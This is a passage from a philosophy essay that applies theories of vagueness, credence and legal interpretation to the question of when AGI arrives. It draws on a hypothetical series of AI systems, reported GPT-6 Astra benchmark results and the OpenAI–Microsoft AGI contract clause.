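Part of this dispute is about what Astra can do. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. With the second set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had warned from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

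Other evidence is also incomplete. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own benchmark of economically valuable work, although its charter defines AGI in terms of such work. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already objected to earlier announcements in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that high benchmark scores don't establish flexibility in the real world.

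More testing can settle most of these questions. Someone could publish the GDPval results, or give Astra and a class of eight-year-olds the same hundred tasks.

Both of Astra's ARC scores are accurate, so testing can't settle which one represents it. The choice depends on whether the software that preserves Astra's reasoning counts as part of the system. Bauschard (2026) notes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that people rely on notebooks and calculators too, so it isn't obvious that a machine must do without its tools. A similar question arises over credit for a proof. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. As the AGI Society says, Astra can't necessarily do alone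 what several systems did together.

### Disagreements about meaning

Huang's earlier declaration, in March 2026, shows how two people can seem to disagree about AGI without contradicting each other. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him about an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI in this sense already existed, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Few AI researchers accept this definition. If a researcher replies that AI can't yet match the full range of human skills, the researcher and Huang may both be right.

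One way to detect such cases is to ask both sides to restate their claims without the word "AGI". Huang could say that an AI could build a billion-dollar company, at least briefly, and the researcher could say that no AI learns a new trade as well as a person does. If each accepts the other's restated claim, they disagreed only about what the word means.

Bauschard lists six things people mean by "AGI": a human-level generalist, an efficient learner, an economic worker, an autonomous agent, an inventor of new ideas, and the beginning of an era. He thinks Brockman uses the last meaning when he talks of an "AGI era", which makes it a claim about history that is hard to test. People can also change standards partway through an argument. Forrester complains that Marcus helped develop a definition of AGI but then judged Astra by his own ten tasks, several of which seem to require superintelligence.

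A dispute about how to define AGI may be partly about a hidden cutoff. If people with competing definitions are all trying to capture one shared meaning, they disagree about where a single boundary is.

### What would remain

Suppose that two evaluators, Ana and Ben, know everything about what S62 can do and have agreed to use "AGI" for AI that does most intellectual work as well as most professionals. "Most intellectual work" is vague, and S62 is a borderline case. Ana says that S62 is AGI, and Ben says that it isn't.

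The two sides in the Astra dispute hadn't agreed on a definition of AGI, and important test results were missing. The dispute is therefore no evidence that people ever disagree only about a hidden cutoff, although they might once they have resolved their other disagreements.

For an epistemicist, the dispute between Ana and Ben is factual, but neither of them knows the answer. In the earlier example, S62 is the first AGI, so Ana is right and Ben is wrong. But small differences in usage could have put the cutoff anywhere from S59 to S65. Ana doesn't know that she is right, because with slightly stricter usage she could easily have said the same thing and been wrong.

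It seems to follow that Ana and Ben should both suspend judgement. Sorensen gives this advice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for any dispute over an absolute borderline case. He says that someone who learns her ferry is borderline seaworthy is not free to believe that it is seaworthy. Wright, by contrast, holds that either opinion is permissible in a borderline case. Sorensen argues, as the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford did, that people may not believe more than their evidence supports. William James disagreed, and thought a person may believe without enough evidence when the question is momentous and she can't avoid taking a side. The arrival of AGI may be momentous, but Ana and Ben can avoid taking a side by reporting exactly what S62 does without using the word "AGI".

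People can also suspend judgement too early. Sorensen points out that a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, although the question of where it begins may sound too vague to have an answer. Murder inquiries sometimes stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded that people should never give up on a question by declaring it indeterminate. That goes too far when the question is how few grains can make a heap, but it is good advice about Astra, because so much of the evidence was still missing.

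### Dorr's no-ignorance view

Other theories of vagueness give different verdicts on Ana and Ben:

| View | Is Ana or Ben right? | Are they ignorant of a fact? | What should they do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemicism | Ana is | Yes | Suspend judgement |
| Dorr's view | One of them is, but it is indeterminate which | Not determinately | Describe S62 without a plain yes or no |
| No fact of the matter | Neither is | No | Drop the question |
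| Negotiation | Neither is, but one may have the better proposal | No | Argue about how best to use "AGI" |

Dorr thinks people hesitate over borderline cases because either answer would mislead. He imagines two explorers looking for fruit trees who can signal to each other only by hooting or yelping. A hoot makes the listener expect more fruit, and a yelp makes him expect less. If the listener can see that his partner has found a tree but can't see the fruit, she can also stay silent. When she finds a tree with 65 fruit, a middling number, she stays silent because a hoot would make him expect too many and a yelp too few. She may have counted every fruit, so ignorance doesn't explain her silence.

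Something similar could happen if a government minister who hadn't seen the test results asked Ana whether S62 was AGI. If she said yes, the minister would expect a more capable system than S62, and if she said no, a less capable one. "I don't know" would also mislead, by suggesting that Ana hadn't studied the results. It would be the right answer if the minister had asked whether S62 scored at least 65 percent on an exam and Ana knew only that the score was between 60 and 70. So people say "I don't know" in cases of ordinary ignorance but avoid saying it in borderline cases.

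Dorr's view conflicts with the common assumption that nobody knows the answer in a borderline case. Applied to S62, the conflict runs like this:

1. Ana doesn't know that S62 is AGI, and she doesn't know that it isn't. (This is the common assumption.)
2. Ana isn't ignorant of any fact about whether S62 is AGI. So it is not the case that S62 is AGI and she doesn't know it, and it is not the case that S62 isn't AGI and she doesn't know that. (This is Dorr's view.)
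3. By the first halves of 1 and 2, S62 is not AGI.
4. By the second halves of 1 and 2, S62 is AGI.

Dorr avoids the contradiction by refusing to assert 1. He says it is indeterminate whether Ana knows S62 is AGI, and indeterminate whether she knows it isn't. He thinks the same is usually true of belief. If you ask Ana whether she *thinks* S62 is AGI, "sort of" may be the best answer.

This alternative matters because Dorr keeps excluded middle, the principle behind the main argument for a cutoff. He can agree that S62 is AGI or it isn't, and that the series has a first AGI, without agreeing that there is a fact that everyone is ignorant of. Epistemicists need a separate reason to say that people lack knowledge about borderline cases.

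The reactions to Astra fit Dorr's account fairly well. Bauschard's verdict was "Proto-AGI", and Forrester accepted in the title of its article that AGI has arrived but called it barely competent. Both descriptions tell a reader more than a plain yes or no would. An epistemicist can accept this explanation of what people say and add that there is also something they don't know. People hesitate even when thinking alone, with nobody to mislead. Dorr suggests that this is because they have no firm habit of answering, since such a habit would mislead others in conversation. That is plausible, but many people will still find it easier to believe that Ana doesn't know than that it is indeterminate whether she knows.

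### No fact, or a negotiation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the no-fact view to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who wrote in 1902 that a statement is vague when the speaker's "habits of language were indeterminate". On this view, Ana and Ben's question about S62 is incomplete, and they have nothing to discover. Under either this view or epistemicism, they should stop arguing. The theories disagree about whether Ana was right before she stopped. Neither she nor Ben could settle that by observation, so the choice between the theories depends on the arguments about logic and usage. Johnson's complaint that there is no stable definition to judge Astra by is closer to the no-fact view, whereas Knoop, who says that evidence is lacking, talks as if there were something to find out.

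Ana and Ben might also be negotiating how to use the word, as in MacFarlane's account. Some people in the AGI dispute do this openly. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, recommends declaring that AGI has arrived as a "strategic countermove", to stop AI companies from raising ever more money for a goal that keeps receding. Musser thinks the only reason to draw a precise line is that someone has "decided enough is enough". Marcus, who thinks the question is scientific, was objecting to negotiation by announcement when he accused Huang of trying to take the question over "by corporate fiat".

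A successful negotiation over a word's meaning replaces the original question with a new one that sounds the same. Sorensen gives the example of a two-headed man who loses one head. If a speaker stipulates that "decapitate" means "remove a head", the man has been decapitated, but this answers only the new question. Sorensen says people should judge such stipulations by how simple and useful they are and how well they fit existing usage. If Ana and Ben agree to count S62 as AGI because the safety rules for AGI ought to cover it, they may have made a good decision without learning whether S62 was AGI in the old sense.

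An epistemicist can accept that people negotiate and still believe that the old question has an answer. But that answer doesn't explain why Ana and Ben argue or how they come to agree. Missing evidence, different definitions and competing interests seem enough to explain the arguments about Astra. The case for a hidden cutoff for "AGI" rests on the logical argument from the series, not on the fact that people argue about arrival.

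### Facts that nobody can know

Many people will object that if nobody could ever know whether S62 is AGI, there is no fact to know. This objection relies on the principle that every truth is knowable. In 1963, the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that causes serious trouble for that principle.

Suppose that a certain oak had an even number of leaves at noon on 1 June 1650, and that nobody ever knows this because nobody counted them. Call the statement that the number was even E. Now consider a longer statement: "E is true, and nobody ever knows that E is true." Fitch's argument then goes as follows:

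1. The longer statement is true, because both of its parts are true.
2. If every truth is knowable, somebody could know the longer statement.
3. Anyone who knew it would know both parts, and so would know E.
4. Nobody can know something false. So if somebody knew the longer statement, its second part would be true, and nobody would ever know E.
5. In that situation, somebody would know E and nobody would know E, which is a contradiction.

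So the longer statement is true, but nobody could know it. The same argument works for any truth that nobody ever knows. Either people eventually know every truth, including the number of leaves on every tree in 1650, or there are truths that nobody could know. The first is incredible, so it can't be a general rule that every fact is knowable.

Fitch's argument helps epistemicists less than it may seem to. Somebody could have known E by counting the leaves, and the longer statement is unknowable only because it includes the claim that its own first part is unknown. "S62 is the first AGI" makes no claim about what anyone knows. An opponent can therefore hold that every truth is knowable unless it is partly about what people know, and Fitch's argument doesn't refute this narrower principle.

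An intuitionist like Wright can also reply that, in intuitionistic logic, the principle that every truth is knowable implies only that if E is true, it is not the case that nobody ever knows it. Concluding that somebody does know it requires eliminating a double negation, which intuitionists don't allow in general. They can therefore keep the principle without saying that people eventually know every truth, though it is still odd to deny that a fact about leaves could stay unknown forever.

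The narrower principle needs its own support. Wright's argument about "yellow" was one attempt to provide it, but it is weaker for a word like "AGI", which people don't apply just by looking. Williamson also doesn't need to reject the principle, because he leaves open whether a much more powerful mind could know the answer in a borderline case. If one could, the cutoff is knowable after all. The objection is a bigger problem for Sorensen, who says no possible mind could know where the cutoff is. Fitch's argument shows that some truths are unknowable, but Sorensen still has to give a reason to think truths about cutoffs are among them.

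### Knowing that AGI has arrived

People may be able to know that AGI has arrived even if nobody can ever know which system was the first AGI. Suppose developers release one system from the series each month, starting with S58 in December.

| Month | Newest system | Has AGI arrived? | What people can know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December | S58 | no | that AGI has not arrived |
| January | S59 | no | neither |
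| April | S62 | yes | neither |
| June | S64 | yes | neither |
| July | S65 | yes | that AGI has arrived |
| October | S68 | yes | that AGI has arrived, and that they know this |

"AGI has arrived" means that at least one system so far is AGI. The statement becomes true in April, but until July it is false on the strictest of the seven meanings that "AGI" could easily have had, because S65 is the first AGI on that meaning. Once S65 exists, the statement is true on all seven meanings, and vagueness no longer prevents people from knowing it. The ignorance about *whether* AGI has arrived lasts from January to June.

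"AGI arrived with S62" is also true, but on only one of the seven meanings, and no later release changes that. In October, people can know that AGI had arrived by July, but not that it had arrived by April, May or June. Better tests of S62 wouldn't help, because its abilities were never in doubt. As long as people rely on their ordinary grasp of the word, they will never know *when* AGI arrived.

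They can still know roughly when it arrived. The first AGI appears between January and July on each of the seven meanings, so from July on, people can know that AGI arrived that year. They couldn't know the year if the releases came nine months later. S59 to S61 would then appear from October to December and S62 to S65 from January to April, so AGI would arrive in the first year on three of the meanings and in the second on the other four.

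People who announce AGI during the borderline months never find out whether they were right. Suppose one laboratory announces it in February, with S60, and another in May, with S63. Only the May announcement is true. By October, everyone can know that AGI exists, and both laboratories may feel vindicated. But nobody can know that S63 was AGI, since it doesn't qualify under the two strictest meanings, or that S60 wasn't, since it qualifies under the two most lenient.

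This assumes that progress continues and that "AGI" keeps its meaning. If development stopped permanently at S64, AGI would have arrived and nobody would ever know it. On Jackman's view, by contrast, later speakers might settle even the exact date.

In his January 2026 essay, Sloan announces that AGI is here and that "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know". An epistemicist can accept both claims if some system is already well past the cutoff, but Sloan's reasons are different. He takes "general" to be the key word, and by that standard he is willing to date the threshold to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a language model that beat specialised models at a wide range of language tasks. He compares passing the threshold to crossing into another state without noticing the sign, whereas epistemicism holds that a vague word has a cutoff that nothing marks and no one can locate.

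### Disagreement on the approach

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared approaching AGI to driving into the San Francisco Bay Area. In Nevada, the passengers can all agree that they haven't arrived and on which way to go, without defining exactly what counts as the Bay Area. The definition starts to matter as they get closer. At Vacaville, a city between Sacramento and San Francisco, one passenger may say that they have arrived and another that they have an hour to go. In the middle of Oakland, they all agree that they have arrived.

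The same thing happens in the series. Suppose that people's guesses about the cutoff are spread evenly over the seven systems from S59 to S65, and pick two people at random. They both say that S58 is not AGI. The chance that they disagree is 24 percent for S59, 41 percent for S60, and 49 percent for S61 and S62. It then falls to 41 percent for S63 and 24 percent for S64, and at S65 they agree once more. For example, three in seven people put the cutoff above S62, so the chance that exactly one of the two does is 2 × 3/7 × 4/7, or about 49 percent. (The disagreement peaks around the cutoff only because the guesses happen to be centred on it. If most people guessed too high, the peak would come later, so nobody could use it to find the cutoff.)

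Disagreement can therefore grow even as everyone learns more about what the systems can do. When all AI was narrow, a person who cared about economic work and a person who cared about efficient learning agreed that no system was AGI, so they had no reason to notice that their standards differed. Different definitions can also prolong a dispute much more than vagueness does. In the earlier example, the economic definition puts the first AGI at S58 and Chollet's puts it at S74, so people who use different definitions disagree about all 16 systems from S58 to S73.

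Huxiu draws the opposite conclusion from the arguments about Astra. It says the dispute would have disappeared if a system had crossed the threshold, so the size of the dispute shows that AGI has not arrived. But on the approach Irving describes, disagreement should be greatest close to the boundary, on both sides of it. In the worked example, people still disagree about S62, S63 and S64, all of which are AGI. A large dispute is some evidence that no system yet counts as AGI by everyone's standard, but it can't show whether the newest system is just short of the cutoff or just past it.

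## Probabilities and decisions when the cutoff is hidden

People sometimes have to act on a question they can't answer. An investor may bet that a system is AGI, or an expert may sit on a panel that has to decide whether it is. If "AGI" has a hidden cutoff, they can treat the cutoff's location like any other unknown fact and assign probabilities to it.

Suppose Ana knows everything about what the systems can do. She is sure that the first AGI is one of the seven systems from S59 to S65, the range within which small changes in how people use "AGI" could have moved the cutoff. She has no reason to favour any of them, so she gives each a probability of 1/7. S62 is AGI if the first AGI is S59, S60, S61 or S62, so the probability that it is AGI is 4/7, or about 57 percent.

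Ana can have this credence, or degree of belief, and still follow Sorensen's advice to suspend judgement. Someone who thinks a coin is slightly more likely to land heads doesn't believe that it will.

Her probabilities also help explain why the tolerance principle is tempting. "S61 is not AGI but S62 is" has a probability of only 1/7. If we divide every step of the series into 10,000 smaller ones, the seven possible cutoffs become 70,000, and the chance that any particular improvement crosses the cutoff falls to 1 in 70,000. Ana can then be almost certain of each instance of the principle, although she is certain that one of them is false.

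The source of the probabilities is harder to explain. A fair lottery gives every ticket the same chance, but nothing similar makes S59 as likely to be the first AGI as S62. If Ana thought the systems at either end of the range were less likely to be the first AGI, she might weight the seven systems 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The probability that S62 is AGI would then be 10/16, or 62.5 percent. It is hard to see what evidence could show that these weights were better or worse than equal ones.

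### Schiffer's two kinds of doubt

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks that doubt about a borderline case differs in kind from ordinary uncertainty. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, explains the contrast. Someone who is fairly confident that she left her glasses in her office thinks they are probably there, and she could find out by looking. Someone who half-believes that a soldier is tall may already be looking at him in good light. As shorter and shorter soldiers march past, she becomes less inclined to call them tall, but it would be odd for her to say that they are less *likely* to be tall.

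Schiffer also thinks the two kinds of doubt follow different rules. Suppose a man loses his hairs one by one and gains a little fat each time, until he is a borderline case of both "fat" and "bald". An observer who can't weigh him or count his hairs might think there is a 0.6 chance that he weighs more than 220 lb and a 0.6 chance that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If these are independent, she should think the chance of both is 0.36. But if she is somewhat inclined to call him fat and somewhat inclined to call him bald, it seems reasonable for her to be just as inclined to call him fat and bald. On Schiffer's rules, belief in "P and Q" is as strong as the weaker of the two beliefs, and belief in "P or Q" is as strong as the stronger.

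As Wright points out, this would be a serious problem for epistemicists. They think "bald" has an exact cutoff just as "fewer than 7,000 hairs" does, so both doubts are about exact facts that the observer has too little evidence to settle. The same rules of probability should then apply to both.

The difference can be large for AGI. Suppose a system counts as AGI only if it reaches human level in all ten abilities in Google DeepMind's framework, and a new system is a borderline case in each, with a 4/7 probability of reaching human level. If the ten cutoffs are independent, the probability that it reaches human level in all ten is (4/7)^10, or about 0.4 percent. An epistemicist should then be almost certain that the system isn't AGI, while someone who followed Schiffer's rules could still be slightly inclined to say that it is.

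In *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, MacFarlane agrees with Schiffer about such cases. He thinks it isn't irrational to be about as confident that Harry is bald, thin and nice as that he is bald. An epistemicist could answer that the cutoffs aren't independent. If "human level" is lenient for memory, it is probably lenient for reasoning too, and if all ten cutoffs moved together exactly, the probability would stay at 4/7. Such dependence is plausible for the ten abilities, but less so for words with little in common, such as "shiny" and "old", which MacFarlane applies to two coins.

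However, Schiffer's rules have their own problems. MacFarlane adapts an example from Rosanna Keefe about two men of slightly different heights, and it works equally well for S61 and S62. Suppose Ana believes that S61 is AGI to degree 3/7 and that S62 is AGI to degree 4/7. By Schiffer's rule for "not", she believes that S62 is not AGI to degree 1 − 4/7 = 3/7. She must then believe "S61 is AGI and S62 is not" to degree 3/7, the same degree as "S61 and S62 are both AGI". But S62 is at least as good as S61 at everything, so the first of these should have degree 0, as it does on ordinary probabilities.

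Schiffer's rules also break down when a person has both kinds of doubt at once. MacFarlane imagines someone who doesn't know how much hair Frank has or how tall Mary is, and who would find some of the possibilities borderline. By Schiffer's basic law, this person's degrees of belief of both kinds in "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" and in its negation should add up to 1, but Schiffer's other rules make them add up to 0.97. MacFarlane still finds the distinction between the two kinds of doubt compelling and hopes someone will work out better rules for it.

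Wright doubts that the distinction can explain what vagueness is. He observes that beliefs involving deliberately incomplete words don't multiply either, so a contract that left the status of S40 to S80 open might produce the same kind of doubt as an ordinary vague word. He also asks why people have this kind of doubt. If something about the word "AGI" produces it, that feature makes the word vague, and the doubt is only an effect. If nothing about the word produces it, people could have the same doubt about anything, even whether it will snow tomorrow. Neither point helps epistemicists much, because the doubt could be an effect of vagueness and still not be ordinary uncertainty.

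### Field's missing belief

Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, calls the epistemicist position "beyond belief". He thinks it blurs the difference between facts that nobody can check and questions with no factual answer. Physics may imply that nobody could ever learn certain details about the inside of a black hole, but those details still seem factual. Field can't believe that there is a similar hidden fact about whether a moderately wealthy man is rich.

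In Field's model, people believe a claim only to the extent that they think it is *determinately* true. Suppose Ben has heard only rumours about a new system, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is determinately AGI, a 20 percent chance that it is determinately not AGI, and a 50 percent chance that it is borderline. His degree of belief that it is AGI is 0.3, and his degree of belief that it isn't is 0.2. These add up to only 0.5 because he thinks the system has a 50 percent chance of being borderline. But his degree of belief that it either is or isn't AGI is still 1, so Field can keep excluded middle.

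If Ben then learns that the system is definitely borderline, his degrees of belief that it is AGI and that it isn't both fall to 0. For Field, this is part of regarding a question as having no determinate answer. Ben thinks it is pointless to speculate, rather than being undecided between two possible facts.

The table compares the three approaches for someone who is certain that S61 and S62 are borderline cases. The unrelated claim in the last row is also borderline, and Ana leans towards it as strongly as she leans towards "S62 is AGI".

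| Statement | Ana's probabilities | Schiffer's rules | Field's rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S62 is AGI | 4/7 | 4/7 | 0 |
| S62 is not AGI | 3/7 | 3/7 | 0 |
| S62 is AGI or it isn't | 1 | 4/7 | 1 |
| S61 is AGI and S62 isn't | 0 | 3/7 | 0 |
| S62 is AGI and an unrelated borderline claim is true | 16/49 | 4/7 | 0 |

Field's rules avoid the absurd result about S61 and S62, but they require someone who is certain that S60 and S64 are both borderline to have no belief at all that either is AGI. Most people would feel more inclined to call S64 AGI than S60, which Ana's probabilities and Schiffer's rules allow but Field's rules don't.

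Another approach combines vagueness and uncertainty in a single number. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual (2017)* discusses a proposal by Nicholas J. J. Smith, a degree theorist, that degree of belief is expected truth-value. If Ben thinks "this is AGI" is equally likely to be 0.4 true or 0.8 true of a new system, his degree of belief should be 0.6. This number looks like an ordinary probability, but it partly measures how true the claim is rather than how likely it is to be true.

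### A bet that nobody can settle

A common way to measure credence is to ask how much someone would pay for a bet. Suppose Ana can buy a ticket that pays $100 if S62 is AGI. With a credence of 4/7, she should apparently pay up to about $57.

But all the test results are already in, and nobody will ever be able to show whether the ticket has won, so Ana will never collect. The ticket is worth nothing to her even if S62 is AGI. If the seller appoints a referee, the ticket's value depends on what Ana expects the referee to say. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a "yes", the ticket is worth $30, although her credence that S62 is AGI is still 4/7.

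If an all-knowing referee always ruled correctly, Ana should pay up to $57 for this ticket. Someone who followed Field's rules and was certain that S62 was borderline would pay nothing for either this ticket or the opposite one. He would turn down both at $10 each, even though together they would cost $20 and pay $100. But in Field's model, the ordinary laws of probability apply whenever someone is certain that a question has a determinate answer. Anyone who believes that a referee can always get the answer right must believe there is one, so he should start betting as Ana does.

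A similar problem affects a test of Schiffer's rules. Suppose a ticket pays $100 only if S62 is AGI and an unrelated borderline claim is true. Ana should pay up to about $33 for it, while someone who followed Schiffer's rules might pay $57. Over many such tickets, he could expect to lose about $24 on each, but only if the claims have hidden answers of the kind epistemicists believe in. Bets about borderline cases therefore can't show which of the three approaches is correct without assuming that one of them is.

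In most practical decisions, whether S62 is AGI doesn't matter. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know what S62 can do to a computer network. She already knows that, so she would learn nothing more about the danger by finding out that S62 was AGI.

The question does matter when someone has made a commitment that uses the word "AGI". Suppose a laboratory has promised to pause training once it has built AGI, and its newest system is S62. With Ana's probabilities, it should pause if 4/7 times the harm of breaking the promise is greater than 3/7 times the harm of an unnecessary pause, which means that breaking the promise is more than three-quarters as bad as pausing unnecessarily. If Field is right, there is no hidden fact about whether the promise applies, and the laboratory has to decide how to interpret it.

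### Stipulated tests

Forecasters and lawyers usually avoid the problem by choosing an exact criterion. Forecasters might count AGI as having arrived when a system first scores at least 85 percent on a named exam, under stated conditions and before a stated date. The conditions need as much care as the pass mark. With a pass mark of 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have passed under one of its two set-ups and failed under the other.

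A good criterion replaces doubt about a word with doubt about a future event. A forecaster who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a system will meet it by 2030 has an ordinary credence, and someone can eventually check how accurate such forecasts are. Even Schiffer and Field would apply the usual laws of probability to this credence.

But the new question differs from the old one. Suppose S60 is the first system to pass the exam. Everyone can know that it passed, but the probability that it is AGI is only 2/7, because S60 is AGI only if the first AGI is S59 or S60. A forecasting site could then correctly record that AGI had arrived under its rules, even though, on Ana's probabilities, AGI in the ordinary sense probably hadn't arrived.

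There are still good practical reasons to draw a sharp line, as Mosdell has argued. With an exact pass mark, a company can know in advance which rules will apply to its next system, and both sides of a contract can plan around the same event. These advantages don't depend on putting the line where "AGI" really begins. Pass marks at S60 and S64 would both be exact, so people can choose between them by asking which would have better consequences.

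### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The license was to exclude AGI itself. Huxiu describes the clause as insurance for OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity, since it would stop one company from owning such an important technology.

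At first, OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* quotes OpenAI's website as saying that "The board determines when we've attained AGI". The board had to apply the charter's vague definition to its own company's product, and deciding that the product was AGI would have cut off the company's main investor.

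The companies reportedly made the standard more exact in 2023 by adding the condition about $100 billion in profits. According to The Decoder, the agreement also required systems that could outperform people at most commercially valuable work. The $100 billion figure came from the maximum profits that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, so it measured what the company owed them, not how intelligent a system was. The condition was also still somewhat vague, because the systems needed only the *ability* to generate the profits, which someone would have to estimate rather than add up from past earnings.

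On 28 October 2025, the companies announced a new agreement. As Microsoft (2025) described it, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement named no panel members and gave no criteria. Several of Microsoft's rights depended on the outcome:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
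- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

The third provision greatly reduced the stakes, because Microsoft would no longer lose access to OpenAI's models when AGI arrived. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

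Two months later they changed the agreement again. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement didn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Huxiu reports that Greg Brockman said in September that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement.

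The companies never had to find out where AGI begins, because they agreed to use a profit figure, then a panel, and finally calendar dates, which leave very little to argue about. No one learned anything from these changes about the cutoff for "AGI" in its ordinary sense.

### What a panel does with a borderline case

If OpenAI had declared S62 to be AGI while the October 2025 terms were in force, the panel could have checked whether OpenAI had described S62 accurately. But if S62 was a borderline case, an accurate description wouldn't have settled whether it was AGI.

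Sorensen argues that judges who rule on absolute borderline cases can't sincerely claim to know the answer, because no possible inquiry could reveal it. A judge who presents such a ruling as a discovery claims knowledge she doesn't have. The same applies to a panel that says it has verified that S62 is AGI.

A panel could avoid insincerity by verifying only what its members know. It would then turn down S62, S63 and S64, although all three are AGI, and accept S65. Microsoft said that its exclusive rights would last until AGI and that the revenue share would last until the panel *verified* AGI. The companies may have had one event in mind, but if epistemicism is true, the exclusive rights would end when AGI arrives with S62, and the revenue share would continue until this cautious panel verified S65.

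Alternatively, the panel could rule for whichever answer was more probable. Using Ana's probabilities, it would accept S62 (4/7) and reject S61 (3/7). If its members instead thought the first AGI was equally likely to be any system from S59 to S67, they would reject S62 (4/9). The contract's line would then depend on the members' opinions about the cutoff rather than on the cutoff itself.

Scott Soames thinks epistemicism makes it hard to see why anyone would leave such decisions to a judge or panel. *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* (Silk 2019) discusses Soames's example of an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park, where a judge must decide whether a skateboard is a vehicle. It would make sense to allow skateboards if the ban is meant to reduce pollution, and to ban them if it is meant to prevent accidents on crowded paths. Soames thinks a vague law is valuable because it lets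 the judge decide according to the law's purpose. But if "vehicle" has a hidden cutoff, the law already covers skateboards or it doesn't, and the judge's first duty is to follow the more probable answer. Soames thinks a skateboard is probably a vehicle, so an epistemicist judge would have to ban skateboards whichever purpose the law has.

Silk replies that epistemicists can explain the value of delegating hard cases. The lawmakers' reasons for using "vehicle" may be part of the usage that fixes what it means in their ordinance. If so, evidence about their purpose is also evidence about the cutoff, and could justify different rulings in the two cases. If the AGI clause was meant to keep a powerful technology from belonging to one company, a panel could consider whether S62 was powerful enough to raise that concern. If the clause was meant to protect early investors until they had made their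 money, the panel could consider profits instead.

Silk also describes how the law could let a judge rule either way in a borderline case, even though the word already has an exact meaning that nobody can know. The ruling would then determine the word's exact meaning from that point on. Under such a rule, a panel that accepted S62 would make "S62 is AGI" true under the contract without having discovered that it was true before. The members could sincerely say "We rule that S62 counts as AGI", because they wouldn't be claiming to have known it already.

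This seems a good answer to Sorensen's worry, but it gives the hidden cutoff little role. If the panel may rule either way on S62, whether S62 was AGI before the ruling doesn't matter for the contract. A theory without hidden cutoffs could describe the panel's work more simply. In *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, MacFarlane (2020) develops the view that vague words partly express plans. On that view, the ruling on S62 would fill in part of the panel's incomplete plan for using "AGI".

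### Uncertainty and indeterminacy in AI policy

The choice between finding a standard and making one also comes up in AI policy. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) link epistemicism to one approach. They focus mainly on vagueness about whether a system is safe, and distinguish two sources of doubt. *Normative uncertainty* is about features of the environment that a system could learn in order to behave well. *Normative indeterminacy* is the lack of any prior standard or consensus to learn from.

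They say that value alignment, the project of making AI systems follow human values, assumes that people's preferences already have a precise structure that machines could learn. This resembles the epistemicist's belief in an exact cutoff that exists before anyone identifies it. But alignment researchers expect machines to discover the structure, whereas epistemicists think that ordinary speakers can't discover the cutoff. Epistemicism therefore gives little support to a policy of gathering more data until the right line appears, at least once everyone knows what the systems can do.

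Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics alone can't remove this vagueness, and that developers need to deliberate with the people their systems affect. They borrow the idea of a "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses it for options that are similar in importance but too different in kind to rank. They also want people to have ways to object to a system's design, so that developers can change it. An epistemicist can accept this advice, because a government can't decide whether to regulate S62 as AGI from a probability of 4/7 alone. It also has to decide how much the benefits and risks matter, and to whom.
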